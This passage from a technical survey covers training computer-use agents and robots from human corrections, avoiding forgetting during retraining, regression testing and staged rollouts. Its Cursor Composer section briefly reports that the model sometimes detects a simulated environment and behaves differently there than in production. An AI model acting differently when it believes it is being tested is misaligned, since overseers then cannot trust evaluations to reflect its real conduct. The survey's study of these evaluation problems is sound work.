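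In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) asked whether an expert needs to help at every uncertain moment or only at the first. They used a robot model that performed ten simulated tasks, and collected new data for five on which it did poorly. A separate predictor marked the states in which the robot seemed to need help. The researchers then reset the simulator to those states and recorded an expert finishing the task from there. For comparison, they also collected the same number of ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks. They mixed each new dataset with the robot's original training data.

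| New training data | All ten tasks | The five weak tasks | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| Recoveries from the first uncertain state | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Recoveries from every uncertain state | 68.4% | 48.4% | 88.4% |

Ordinary demonstrations made almost no difference, while recoveries from the first uncertain state raised overall success by more than 12 points. Recoveries from every uncertain state took more expert work and did no better (the 4-point difference could be chance). This is probably because the expert continues to the end of the task, so one recovery also covers many of the later difficulties.

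The benefit of recoveries depended on which averages Karli and Fitzgerald used to rescale the robot's measurements before training. When they kept the averages from the original dataset instead of recalculating them, the robot scored 61.6% with recoveries and 60.6% with ordinary demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance. They also reported the best version from each training run, which tends to raise every score. A developer can reset a simulator to any uncertain state, but can't restore a customer's half-finished order to how it was.

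### Corrections for agents that use phones and computers

Developers of computer-use agents have adopted similar methods. For UI-TARS-2, which ByteDance introduced in September 2025, annotators corrected the agent's steps as it worked. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent whose developers also make corrections afterwards, from recorded failures.

Xiaomi collects failed runs from production logs, automated tests and limited releases of new versions. The developers first remove names, phone numbers, account details and order numbers. An annotator then replays a failed run, finds the first key error, and records the right action and a short reason. Annotators don't correct the later errors, because most of them follow from the first. For example, if the agent opens the wrong app at step 2, its next ten taps may all be sensible for that app.

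The corrected action becomes the training label for the step where the agent went wrong. The developers keep the wrong action in the history to create examples of recovering from it. They also keep repeated actions in the history, but don't train the model to imitate them. If the agent taps a frozen button five times and then goes back, the model learns to go back after seeing that the taps had no effect.

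Human corrections are slow, so a stronger model also acts as a teacher. It scores every step while the agent practises on the developers' own devices. If the score stays below a threshold for several steps in a row, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps, corrects the problem and returns control. The agent therefore still reaches most of the situations in the run by itself, and the record includes what went wrong, why the teacher intervened and how the run recovered. Waiting for several low scores avoids interrupting the agent over one odd tap, but the teacher then intervenes only after the first error.

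The finished agent completed 72.0% of tasks on RealMobile, Xiaomi's own test of 100 tasks on real phones, and 78.9% on the public benchmark AndroidWorld. These scores don't show how much the corrections helped, because the developers compared the agent with other models but not with a version of it trained without corrections. The roughly 120,000 recorded trajectories used in the first stage of training, and the two stages of reinforcement learning that followed, could also have raised the scores.

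### How much did corrections help working robots?

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined takeovers with reinforcement learning to train robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes for a factory. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robots attempted each task and people labelled the results as successes or failures. In some runs, an expert operator could take over by remote control.

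A second model, the value function, learned from these results to estimate how many steps remained before success. The developers used it to calculate each action's advantage, or how much better things went than expected:

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

V is the value function's estimate, *o* is what the robot observes, and each ordinary step has a reward *r* of −1. Suppose a robot is nine steps from finishing, so V is −9. A good action leaves it eight steps away, so the action's advantage is −1 − 8 + 9 = 0. If the robot instead drops the cup and needs twenty more steps, the advantage is −1 − 20 + 9 = −12.

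The developers labelled each action "positive" if its advantage was above a threshold, and "negative" otherwise. The robot trained on both kinds of labelled actions, and in use it received the "positive" label as an instruction. This allowed it to learn from its failures without simply copying them. The developers labelled every human correction as positive, whatever the value function estimated, because they assumed that expert operators always correct the robot well.

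Each round of training for the box task used 600 runs without takeovers and 360 in which an operator could step in. The robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but twice as many as it originally had after the second. On the T-shirt and shorts task, two rounds without human corrections increased the hourly rate by 50%. Another experiment, also without corrections, started the robot from a position in which it had often failed to fold a shirt with the collar facing up. It learned to do so 97% of the time.

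The box and shirt tasks were too different for a comparison between them to measure the effect of corrections. But the shirt results show that robots can fix particular faults through practice alone, provided they sometimes succeed. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly help with large mistakes and with finding solutions the robot wouldn't discover by itself. A takeover also disrupts the run. Operators vary in quality and can't easily teach finer points such as speed.

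The evidence for training computer-use agents on corrections comes partly from simulated robots, where researchers have compared corrections with equal amounts of other data. Web pages are different enough from these simulations that developers should run the same comparison themselves.

### What does a takeover mean?

An expert operator takes over because the robot is failing, but a customer may have other reasons. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied these reasons in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* by collecting CowCorpus, recordings of 400 web tasks. Twenty people each carried out ten assigned tasks and ten of their own choice with CowPilot, an open-source web agent that users can pause, override and restart.

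People often took over to correct errors, such as when the agent chose the wrong item or kept repeating an action. But some only realised what they wanted while watching the agent. One person asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, then stepped in when the agent chose one they didn't like. Others helped with dropdown menus and captchas, or stopped the agent in advance because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

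The same action at the pharmacy's checkout could therefore call for different responses from the developer:

| What the user does | Likely reason | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces an unavailable delivery date with an available one | The agent made an error | Train on the correction |
| Changes Thursday to Friday, when both are available | A preference the user hadn't mentioned | Store the preference for that user, or train the agent to ask |
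| Enters a security code from their phone | The agent lacks the information | Train the agent to hand over at this point |
| Presses "place order" just before the agent would have | The user wants to control payments | Leave it out of the failures |

Xiaomi's developers train their agent to stop at captchas and return control to the user, so counting every takeover as a failure would penalize the agent for correct behavior.

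A developer can sometimes tell why a user took over by logging both what the agent planned to do next and what the user did. If the two match, the user probably wanted control. If they differ, the developer can test whether the agent's choice would have worked and look at what other users did on the same page. Asking "Was something wrong, or did you change your mind?" would help with the remaining cases, though many users won't answer.

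People also differ in how readily they take over. Guo and colleagues measured how often each person stepped in, how much they did, how late in the task they did it and whether they gave control back. They used these measures to sort the participants into four groups:

- "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users stepped in often and kept trading control with the agent.
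- "Hands-off" users rarely stepped in at all.
- "Collaborative" users stepped in selectively and early, then handed control back.

The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and with only twenty people, some groups must be small. The share of each type among the general public could be quite different. But even rough differences between users matter when a developer counts takeovers. An agent may have served a hands-on user who takes over in half of her tasks as well as a hands-off user who takes over in one out of fifty. Comparing each user's takeovers with that user's normal rate is therefore fairer than comparing raw counts.

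A task without a takeover may also have gone wrong. The study didn't measure how many errors users missed, but hands-off users had few chances to correct any. Potts and Sudhof found silent failures in chatbot conversations, which suggests that missed errors could be common. Takeovers are best for finding failures that users notice and care enough to fix, so a developer still needs random checks to find the others.

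Guo and colleagues used their data to predict when users would step in, not to teach the agent better actions. Their trained models predicted this 61.4% to 63.4% more accurately than the same kinds of model without the training, and people rated a web agent with these predictions as 36.8% more useful. But the researchers left hands-off users out of the training and test data. A model trained this way learns when people tend to take control, which may not be when the agent is wrong. It could help an agent choose when to ask a question, but it would be a poor way to judge the agent's work.

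In some products, such as OpenAI's Operator, the developer can see that a person took over but not what they did. The developer can still use the log to find the page where the takeover happened, and ask paid experts to continue from a similar page.

### Which of the agent's steps should the developer correct?

People usually take over when they notice a problem, which may be long after the agent caused it. Suppose a user asks an agent to order 20 mg tablets. At step 3 the agent searches for 10 mg tablets, then adds them to the basket and fills in the address correctly. The user notices the mistake at step 12, takes over, removes the tablets and orders the right ones.

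The developer can use this run in several ways. In supervised learning, the choice comes down to which steps count in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here *a* is the action to imitate at step *t*, and *h* is everything the agent has seen and done up to then. If *m* is 1, training makes the action more likely. If *m* is 0, the action remains in the history for later steps, but the agent doesn't learn to copy it.

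If the developer sets *m* to 1 for the whole run, the assistant learns to search for the wrong tablets and correct the order later. The run ended well, so a filter that keeps only successful runs would keep it.

HG-DAgger sets *m* to 1 only for the human's actions, so the assistant learns to remove the wrong tablets at checkout, but nothing discourages the wrong search at step 3. It may keep making the same mistake while getting better at repairing it, and the customer still gets the wrong dose when nobody notices the mistake in time.

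Xiaomi's method would produce two training examples from this run. One would stop at step 3, with a search for 20 mg tablets as its label. The other would keep the wrong steps as history and train the assistant to recover from them. An assistant trained on both would be less likely to make the mistake and better able to recover if it did.

Step 3 can be hard to find. As in the failed command-line runs in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, visible problems may start well after the decisive error, and models that search for that error still often choose the wrong step. The user's first actions after taking over can help. If the user removes an item from the basket, the error probably happened when the assistant added it or earlier. The developer can then work backwards to the first action that conflicts with the request.

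A value function like the one Physical Intelligence used is another way to find the error. Its estimate of the remaining steps should jump at the wrong search, which would mark that action as negative even though the user took over nine steps later. But this works only if the value function can detect from the request and the page that 10 mg is wrong. If the estimate jumps only when the user starts removing items, this method will also place the error at the wrong step.

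The human's actions can also mislead the agent when the person knows something it doesn't. Kelly and colleagues distinguish the full situation, which the human expert can see, from the partial observation the agent receives. When a user types a security code from a text message, the agent can't see where the code came from, so training on that action would teach it to enter a made-up one. The same problem arises if a user picks Friday because they will be at home that day. In these cases, the agent should learn to ask the user, but the developer has to write that label because the recording doesn't contain it.

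Corrections also cover a narrow range of situations, because people step in mainly when something seems wrong. In one of the *RECALL* experiments, Karli and Fitzgerald trained the robot only on recoveries from the first uncertain state, without its original training data. Its overall success rate fell from 59.8% to 28.4%. On the five tasks the recoveries were meant to improve, it succeeded in only one of 250 attempts.

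Customers also make mistakes. They may fix an order in a roundabout way, or give up and choose a different product. Physical Intelligence could reasonably treat its trained operators' corrections as good actions, but a shopping assistant's developer should first check that the customer's changes led to the result the customer had asked for.

To see what the agent has learned, the developer can test the new version from both the page just before the original error and the page where the user took over. If the agent now repairs the basket at checkout but still searches for 10 mg tablets, it has learned to recover from the mistake but not to avoid it.

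## How is the agent retrained without losing what it could do?

Suppose the developer now has 500 corrections and demonstrations for delivery calendars. The simplest next step would be to train the current assistant only on those examples. It would probably get better at calendars, but it might also start looking for a calendar when a user asks it to hail a cab. Calendars may appear in only 5% of requests, yet they would make up all of this training, which would not penalise the assistant for getting worse at other tasks.

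### Why training on failures can erase skills

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so a change made for one task affects others. Researchers call a severe loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. Shang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Control for Continual Learning of GUI Agents Over Application Streams*, approximate the effect of one training step as

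$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta),\, g\rangle.$$

L_old is the loss on the old tasks, which is higher when the agent does worse on them. The gradient *g* comes from the new task, and η is the step size. The term in angle brackets is positive when both tasks need similar changes to the weights, so the new training also helps with the old tasks. If the tasks need opposing changes, the term is negative and every step makes the agent worse at the old tasks.

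*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) contains an extreme example of a model losing abilities in retraining. The model, which was built to interpret other neural networks, failed on 11.6% of about 2,000 test items. Training it only on examples of its failures fixed 26 of these items but caused 304 new failures. Training it on only some types of failure fixed 21 and caused 581 new ones. Mixing in examples that it already handled reduced the new failures to 417 but didn't increase the number fixed. The model didn't improve even on the failures in its training data, so this training may not have been able to fix the weakness.

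In *CGL*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in agents that operate phones. They sorted apps into seven groups, such as shopping and travel, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one group after another. The table shows how much accuracy the model had lost on earlier groups by the end of training, and its final accuracy on all seven.

| Training method | Points lost on earlier groups | Correct steps, all groups |
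|---|---|---|
| Imitation, new group only | 5.73 | 76.9% |
| Imitation, plus 5% old data | 3.11 | 79.8% |
| Imitation, with a penalty for departing from the old version | 1.01 | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 81.5% |
| CGL, which combines imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 82.3% |
| Imitation on all groups at once | – | 83.5% |

A few percentage points of accuracy per step make a large difference over a whole task. The model got every step right in 23.5% of tasks after learning the groups one by one through imitation, and in 41.7% after training on all of them together.

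CGL uses reinforcement learning by default and turns to an expert's demonstration when none of the agent's own attempts fully succeeds. It also removes the part of the imitation update that conflicts with the reinforcement learning update. The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used a learning rate ten times higher for plain imitation, and their reinforcement learning included the same kind of penalty as the third row. The lower learning rate and the penalty may explain much of the difference.

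### How much old data is enough?

Mixing even a little old data into the new training data can greatly reduce forgetting. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a language model on eight tasks in turn, including summarising meetings and completing code, with 5,000 examples of each. Without old data, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. Adding a total of 50 examples from the earlier tasks to each new task's training data reduced the loss to 4.27 points.

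The loss fell further, to 2.29 points, when the researchers replaced the reference answers in the old examples with good answers that the model had written just before the update, and to 0.65 points with ten times as many of these examples. Selecting good answers matters because the model's poor answers worked less well than the reference answers. On science questions, however, the model finished at 86.6% with its own answers and 93.4% with the reference answers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that self-generated examples eliminated forgetting in its tests.

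The current version of a shopping assistant completes many orders correctly, so its developer has plenty of runs to reuse in retraining. The developer should first check these runs for silent failures.

Mixing data can also make the agent improve less on the weakness being retrained. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), five robot models did better overall after training on varied conditions than after training only on new camera angles or only on sensor noise. But they improved less on camera angles than when trained specifically on those, and every model still got worse in at least one respect. The right share of old data probably varies, so a developer could train versions with 1%, 10% and 50% old data and compare what each gains and loses.

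### Does reinforcement learning protect old skills?

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (2025) both found that language models forget less with reinforcement learning than with imitation, mainly because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs. An expert may place a pharmacy order in a way the assistant never would, and copying the expert requires a large change in the assistant's behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful actions that the assistant already takes sometimes. In *RL's Razor*, models forgot more the further their behaviour on the new task moved from the original model's.

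Reinforcement learning still causes forgetting. Shang and colleagues used it to train an agent on eight desktop programs in turn. Its success rate in the first, a media player called VLC, fell from 37.3% to 21.6% by the seventh stage, then recovered to 31.4% after the eighth. These figures are consistent with 17 tasks tried three times each, so the fall represents only about eight fewer successful runs. The overall results are firmer. After three programs, the agent completed 37.7% of tasks across all three with plain training, and 45.7% when each step also included attempts at one old task. The researchers' own method, which restricts changes to the parts of the network that were most active on earlier programs, reached 50.3%.

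Forgetting can happen even when the set of tasks never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate what a model gains from what it later loses. Let *m(q,t)* be its success rate on task *q* at time *t*, and *m\*(q,t)* its best rate so far. Averaged over tasks,

$$\underbrace{\bar m(t)-\bar m(0)}_{\text{net gain}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t)-m(q,0)]}_{\text{gained at some point}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t)-m(q,t)]}_{\text{since lost}}.$$

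The researchers saved the successful attempts from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the models to imitate them, with the attempts presented either in their original order or shuffled. On programming problems, one model gained 41.8 points and lost 12.4 in the original order, for a net gain of 29.4. With the same attempts shuffled, it gained 37.5 and lost 4.3, for a net gain of 33.2.

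The original order causes more forgetting because, in reinforcement learning, a task stops affecting training once the model succeeds at it every time, and later updates can then overwrite the skill. When Shen and colleagues mixed stored successes back into reinforcement learning, the models forgot less and their final accuracy was similar or better. Developers should therefore keep old successes in the training data whichever method they use.

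### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

The developer can continue training from the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) or go back to an earlier one and train on all the old and new data. Continuing takes less compute but carries over any damage from previous rounds. Going back removes that damage, along with whatever the agent has since learned by reinforcement learning, unless the developer has saved its successful runs as training data or repeats the reinforcement learning.

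*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, describes an agent that restarts in every round. It sees only screenshots and acts through the mouse and keyboard. A round has four steps:

1. The developers list the training tasks that the current agent still fails and the kinds of software in which it is weak.
2. Improved teacher models produce new demonstrations of the failed tasks. The developers also add new human recordings and collect more data for the weak areas.
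3. After filtering the data for quality, they train a fresh model on it, always starting from the same checkpoint, which they saved before any training on demonstrations.
4. The new model tries each candidate task for reinforcement learning eight times. The developers keep the tasks that it completes between one and seven times, and train on those.

In the last round, reinforcement learning raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770 after 800 updates. The score then fell to 0.762 by the end of training, after 1,000 updates. The developers chose the checkpoint from the peak. The finished agent scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop work, compared with 73.3 for Qwen3.7, an earlier general model.

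These results support the whole recipe but don't show what restarting contributed, because the teachers, data and practice tasks all changed between rounds. The developers warn against reading the progress between versions as a controlled comparison. The best evidence for restarting is indirect and comes from the phone experiment, where training on all seven groups at once beat every method that trained on them in sequence.

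### Why some tasks teach nothing

Qwen-CUA's training compares 16 attempts at the same task and scores each against the others, as in the Qwen-UI-Agent system. For a task with a simple pass or fail, the scores are:

| Successes out of 16 | Score of each success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When one attempt succeeds and the other 15 fail, training makes the successful attempt's actions much more likely. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, no attempt is better than the others, so the weights don't change, even though the developer has run 16 attempts of up to 100 turns each. The same happens on a task with partial credit if every attempt earns the same amount.

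If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *G* attempts include both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If an agent completes a task one time in 20, its chance of succeeding at least once is 56% with 16 attempts but only 34% with eight. Qwen-CUA's eight-attempt filter would therefore discard about two thirds of such tasks, although the agent could still have learned from many of them. More trial attempts would save some of these tasks but take more compute.

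The filter also removes tasks the agent has mastered, which Shen and colleagues found at risk of being overwritten. Demonstrations in the supervised stage may protect these skills, and the next round's trials can show that the agent has begun to fail a task. But users may have had the worse version for weeks by then, so the developer should test mastered tasks before release.

### Testing a new version

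A regression test checks whether a new version has become worse at something the old one could do. An overall score can miss this. *Beyond Learning* (2026) points out that an updated model can score higher overall and still fail at tasks the previous version handled reliably.

In the invented table of websites from earlier, the agent is given 6,000 retail tasks, 1,500 airline tasks and 200 government forms a week. Suppose a new version raises airline success from 70% to 80%, but lowers retail from 92% to 91% and government forms from 45% to 35%. Each week it completes 150 more airline tasks, 60 fewer retail tasks and 20 fewer forms. The total rises by 70, so a developer who checked only overall success would approve a version that is much worse at forms. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each area, with stricter limits where mistakes do more harm.

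When an area has few test tasks, it helps to run the old and new versions on the same tasks from the same starting state and count the tasks on which their results differ. If the old version alone completes 15 tasks and the new version alone completes five, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Results also vary from run to run, so each version should try each task several times.

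The test should use the same settings as the product. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained on maths with reinforcement learning. In tests that let it reason at length before answering, its score on a hard maths competition fell from 0.458 to 0.222. According to the same account, the same checkpoint can look fine when it is tested without that reasoning.

Old failures make good regression tests only if the developer keeps them out of training. An assistant trained on the corrected pharmacy order may pass the test by remembering which buttons to press. Pioneer Agent's 99.3% figure had this flaw.

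The developer should hold out whole websites as well as removing exact copies, so that the test includes calendars the assistant has never seen. If 40 users failed on the same calendar and 30 of their orders went into training, testing on the other ten would mostly measure how well the assistant remembers that page. If a held-out failure proves important enough to train on, the developer should replace it in the test with a new one.

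A test also becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between versions. Qwen-CUA's score of 0.770 is probably slightly too high, because its developers picked the best of many checkpoints using the same tasks. Developers need a second set of tasks that they use only for the final decision.

### Releasing to a few users first

Tests can't include every website, so a cautious developer gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. Takeovers and abandoned orders are imperfect signs of failure, but they are useful here. If both groups contain similar users, a higher rate of either among those using the new version is likely due to that version.

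To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85%, the developer needs roughly 700 tasks from each version. If users make 10,000 requests a day, a release to 1% of users takes a week to produce that many, while a release to 10% takes less than a day. For an uncommon kind of task, such as government forms, it could take months, so the developer has to rely more on tests for those tasks.

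The developer should keep the previous version ready, along with the prompts and tools that worked with it, so they can switch back at once. Switching back doesn't cancel orders the faulty version already placed. Its trajectories also stay in the logs, so each one needs a label showing which version produced it. Otherwise, in the next round of retraining, the developer may mistake the faulty version's errors for the current agent's weaknesses.

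The release schedule depends on the slowest of these steps. Cursor updates Tab several times a day because its training method needs fresh on-policy data. For Qwen-CUA, a full reinforcement learning run alone takes about five days on 512 GPUs. Frequent releases fix weaknesses sooner but leave less time to notice new ones. A slower schedule makes more sense for a shopping assistant that spends users' money than for a tool whose suggestions people can ignore.

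### Training an assistant overnight

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Time Training*, tested an agent that works for a simulated user during the day and retrains every night, continuing from the previous day's weights. First, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, corrects the day's flawed runs and replays them to check that they work, and the agent learns to imitate the corrected versions. The stronger model then replaces the first bad step in each of a new set of attempts, and the agent finishes the task by itself. The agent is then trained with reinforcement learning, which compares the original and repaired attempts.

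The researchers repeated this for three nights and compared it with two methods that store lessons in an external memory and with another form of reinforcement learning. The score multiplies task completion, efficiency and respect for the user's preferences, so failing on any one of them sharply lowers the total.

| Method, using Qwen3.5-4B | Overall score | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank (memory) | 20.9 | 10.8 |
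| MemEvolve (memory) | 20.6 | 11.1 |
| OpenClaw-RL (reinforcement learning) | 21.8 | 12.8 |
| Sleep-Time Training | 40.8 | 26.4 |

Both stages mattered, since the agent scored only 24.3 with imitation alone and 23.7 with reinforcement learning alone. It scored 39.3 when its instructions contained no hint of the user's preferences, so it seems to have stored some of them in its weights. After the third night, it still scored 45.4 on the first day's tasks and 50.6 on the third day's. It may have forgotten a little of how to do the older tasks, or those tasks may have been harder.

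This is strong evidence that nightly retraining can work, but weaker evidence that lessons are better stored in weights than in memory. All the methods used GPT-5.6-Luna, but only Sleep-Time Training had it write complete demonstrations. The test also covered only one invented user over four days. Training this small model took an average of 12.3 GPU-hours a night, so giving 1,000 users their own versions would take about 500 GPUs running around the clock. A single shared version would need far less computing but couldn't store each person's preferences in the same way.

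### Changing the memory or instructions

A developer can avoid overwriting skills stored in a model's weights by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the agent a memory built from corrections. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, such a memory raised Mistral Large's success rate from 6.4% to 17.0%, and that of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

An agent with a memory of past lessons can still fail at a task it has already completed. After Mistral completed a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt 88% of the time with lessons from pass-or-fail verdicts, but 65% of the time with lessons from corrections. Claude's rate was 83%. Mistral may have repeated its successes less often with corrections because that version had solved more tasks that Mistral could never do unaided.

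Memory has a clear advantage when the developer changes models, because a different model can use it. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% when it was given Claude's accumulated notes, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. Training data built around one model's weaknesses was much less useful to another model in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

Instructions are even easier to inspect. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes how Warp, which makes software for programmers, improves the agents that sort bug reports and review code. Each agent follows a "skill", a text file of instructions. A second agent regularly reads people's comments on the agent's work and proposes a small edit to the file. In one case, the sorting agent left off a label showing that a report was ready for detailed planning. An employee explained why the report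 needed the label, and the second agent drafted a rule for similar reports.

A person reviews each edit before it takes effect and can undo it later by restoring the old file. Warp assumes some feedback will be wrong, so it recommends limiting whose comments count and comparing the agent's output with known good answers. Segner reports how many people use Warp's products but not how much the agents improved, and the article appears on the website of Anthropic, whose models Warp uses. The article explains the method well but is poor evidence that the method works.

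A note that the pharmacy's calendar accepts only clicks may be enough, and the developer can delete it if the site changes. A note is less likely to help an agent that understands the instruction but keeps overshooting the date on a scroll wheel. That agent needs practice that updates its weights. Both changes need regression tests, because a badly worded instruction, like a weight update, can affect every task.

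### How much do agents retain?

*Continual Learning Exam* tested agents whose weights stayed fixed but whose notes and saved procedures carried over between tasks. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a chip design, then reuses its findings to diagnose a fault, repair the design and write a warning for customers.

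Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of model and software. It passed 47.67% of levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each level. Across all 17 combinations, the median pass rate fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.33% at the fifth.

That fall is about what one would expect if agents neither learned nor forgot anything, so it doesn't show that they forget. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would pass all five 9.5% of the time. The later levels also have more requirements, so agents could have learned from the earlier ones and still failed.

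Feedback and the second try raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.33 percentage points. This gain doesn't measure retention either, because an agent can use feedback to fix its current work and remember nothing afterwards. The software around the model made a larger difference. With the same six models and a second try, agents passed an average of 28.17% of levels when run in Hermes-Agent and 16.75% when run in OpenClaw, though these programs differ in more than how they store experience.

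To find out how much agents retain from one task to the next, researchers would have to rerun the exam, erasing the agent's memory before each task and changing nothing else. The CLE team describes this comparison but has not reported results from it.

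## What have deployed systems gained from the loop?

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks, simulators and small experiments, but a few companies have reported results from using feedback from their own products to improve systems already in use. Of the five systems below, only Cursor's Composer is an agent that carries out long series of actions. The others still show which signals companies have been able to use and how much they gained.

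### Alexa's rewritten requests

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Suppose Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and can't find the artist. Some users give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some try again more clearly with "play imagine dragons". If enough users settle on the same wording, Alexa can substitute it the next time it hears the original request.

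To find these substitutions, the researchers used three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. They grouped requests into one session if each came within 45 seconds of the last. A session counted as a failure if the user interrupted Alexa's response or gave up after an error, and as a success otherwise. For a request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, they then calculated

$$\Phi(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t)\,\sum_{n} P^{(n)}(t \mid s),$$

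where the sum adds up the chances of a user getting from *s* to *t* in one step, two steps and so on. The system replaces *s* only if the best *t* has a higher score than the original request's own chance of success. Suppose 60% of the people who said "maj and dragons" went straight on to "imagine dragons", and 90% of those requests succeeded. The score is then 0.54, far above the original's success rate of nearly zero.

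The system updates its list of rewrites every day and drops any that do significantly worse than the original wording. This loop does not retrain Alexa's speech and language models.

Amazon tested the rewrites in an A/B test, which runs two versions side by side on live traffic. Over two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of defective responses by more than 30% among the Alexa requests that the system rewrote. A separate model judged which responses were defective. Three months after release, 11.8 rewrites had significantly helped users for each one that had significantly hurt them.

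One of the bad rewrites turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for "carter four". Ponnusamy and colleagues think such errors can happen when a request fails for a while and users settle for something similar. The rewrites also affect later logs, which record how people react to the new wording instead of the original. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also from Amazon, reports that ignoring this effect led to more errors over time.

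### Cursor Tab

Tab, the code-suggestion model described earlier, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, and a suggestion would only be a distraction. Cursor therefore trained Tab itself to decide when to suggest something. GitHub's Copilot took a different approach in 2022, using a second model trained to filter out poor suggestions.

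Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward. Tab gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does better by not showing it. Different rewards set different thresholds. With 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one, for example, Tab would show only suggestions that users were more likely than not to accept. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab could then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

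The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new model would show 79 and they would accept 38.4% of them, which is again about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

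The new model could have achieved nearly all of this without improving a single suggestion. If it had dropped 21 of every 100 suggestions, all ones that users would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen from 30% to 38%, a relative increase of 27% that doesn't depend on the starting rate. But dropping suggestions at random would have left the acceptance rate unchanged, so the model must have become better at predicting what users would reject, at writing suggestions, or both.

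Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions. The evidence would be stronger if Jackson and colleagues explained how they compared the two models and whether the new one differed in other ways.

### Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, searches a project, edits files and runs commands. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then behaves differently than it does in production.

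Cursor therefore added a training loop based on real users, which has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their responses into rewards.
2. It uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights.
3. It runs the new version on its test suites and looks for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

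One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

It works this fast because the training method needs on-policy data. Reinforcement learning of this kind estimates which way to change the weights θ from

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. Actions with high rewards become more likely and actions with low rewards less so. The average has to be over actions chosen by the current policy, π with weights θ. As soon as the developer updates the weights, the old logs describe a different policy.

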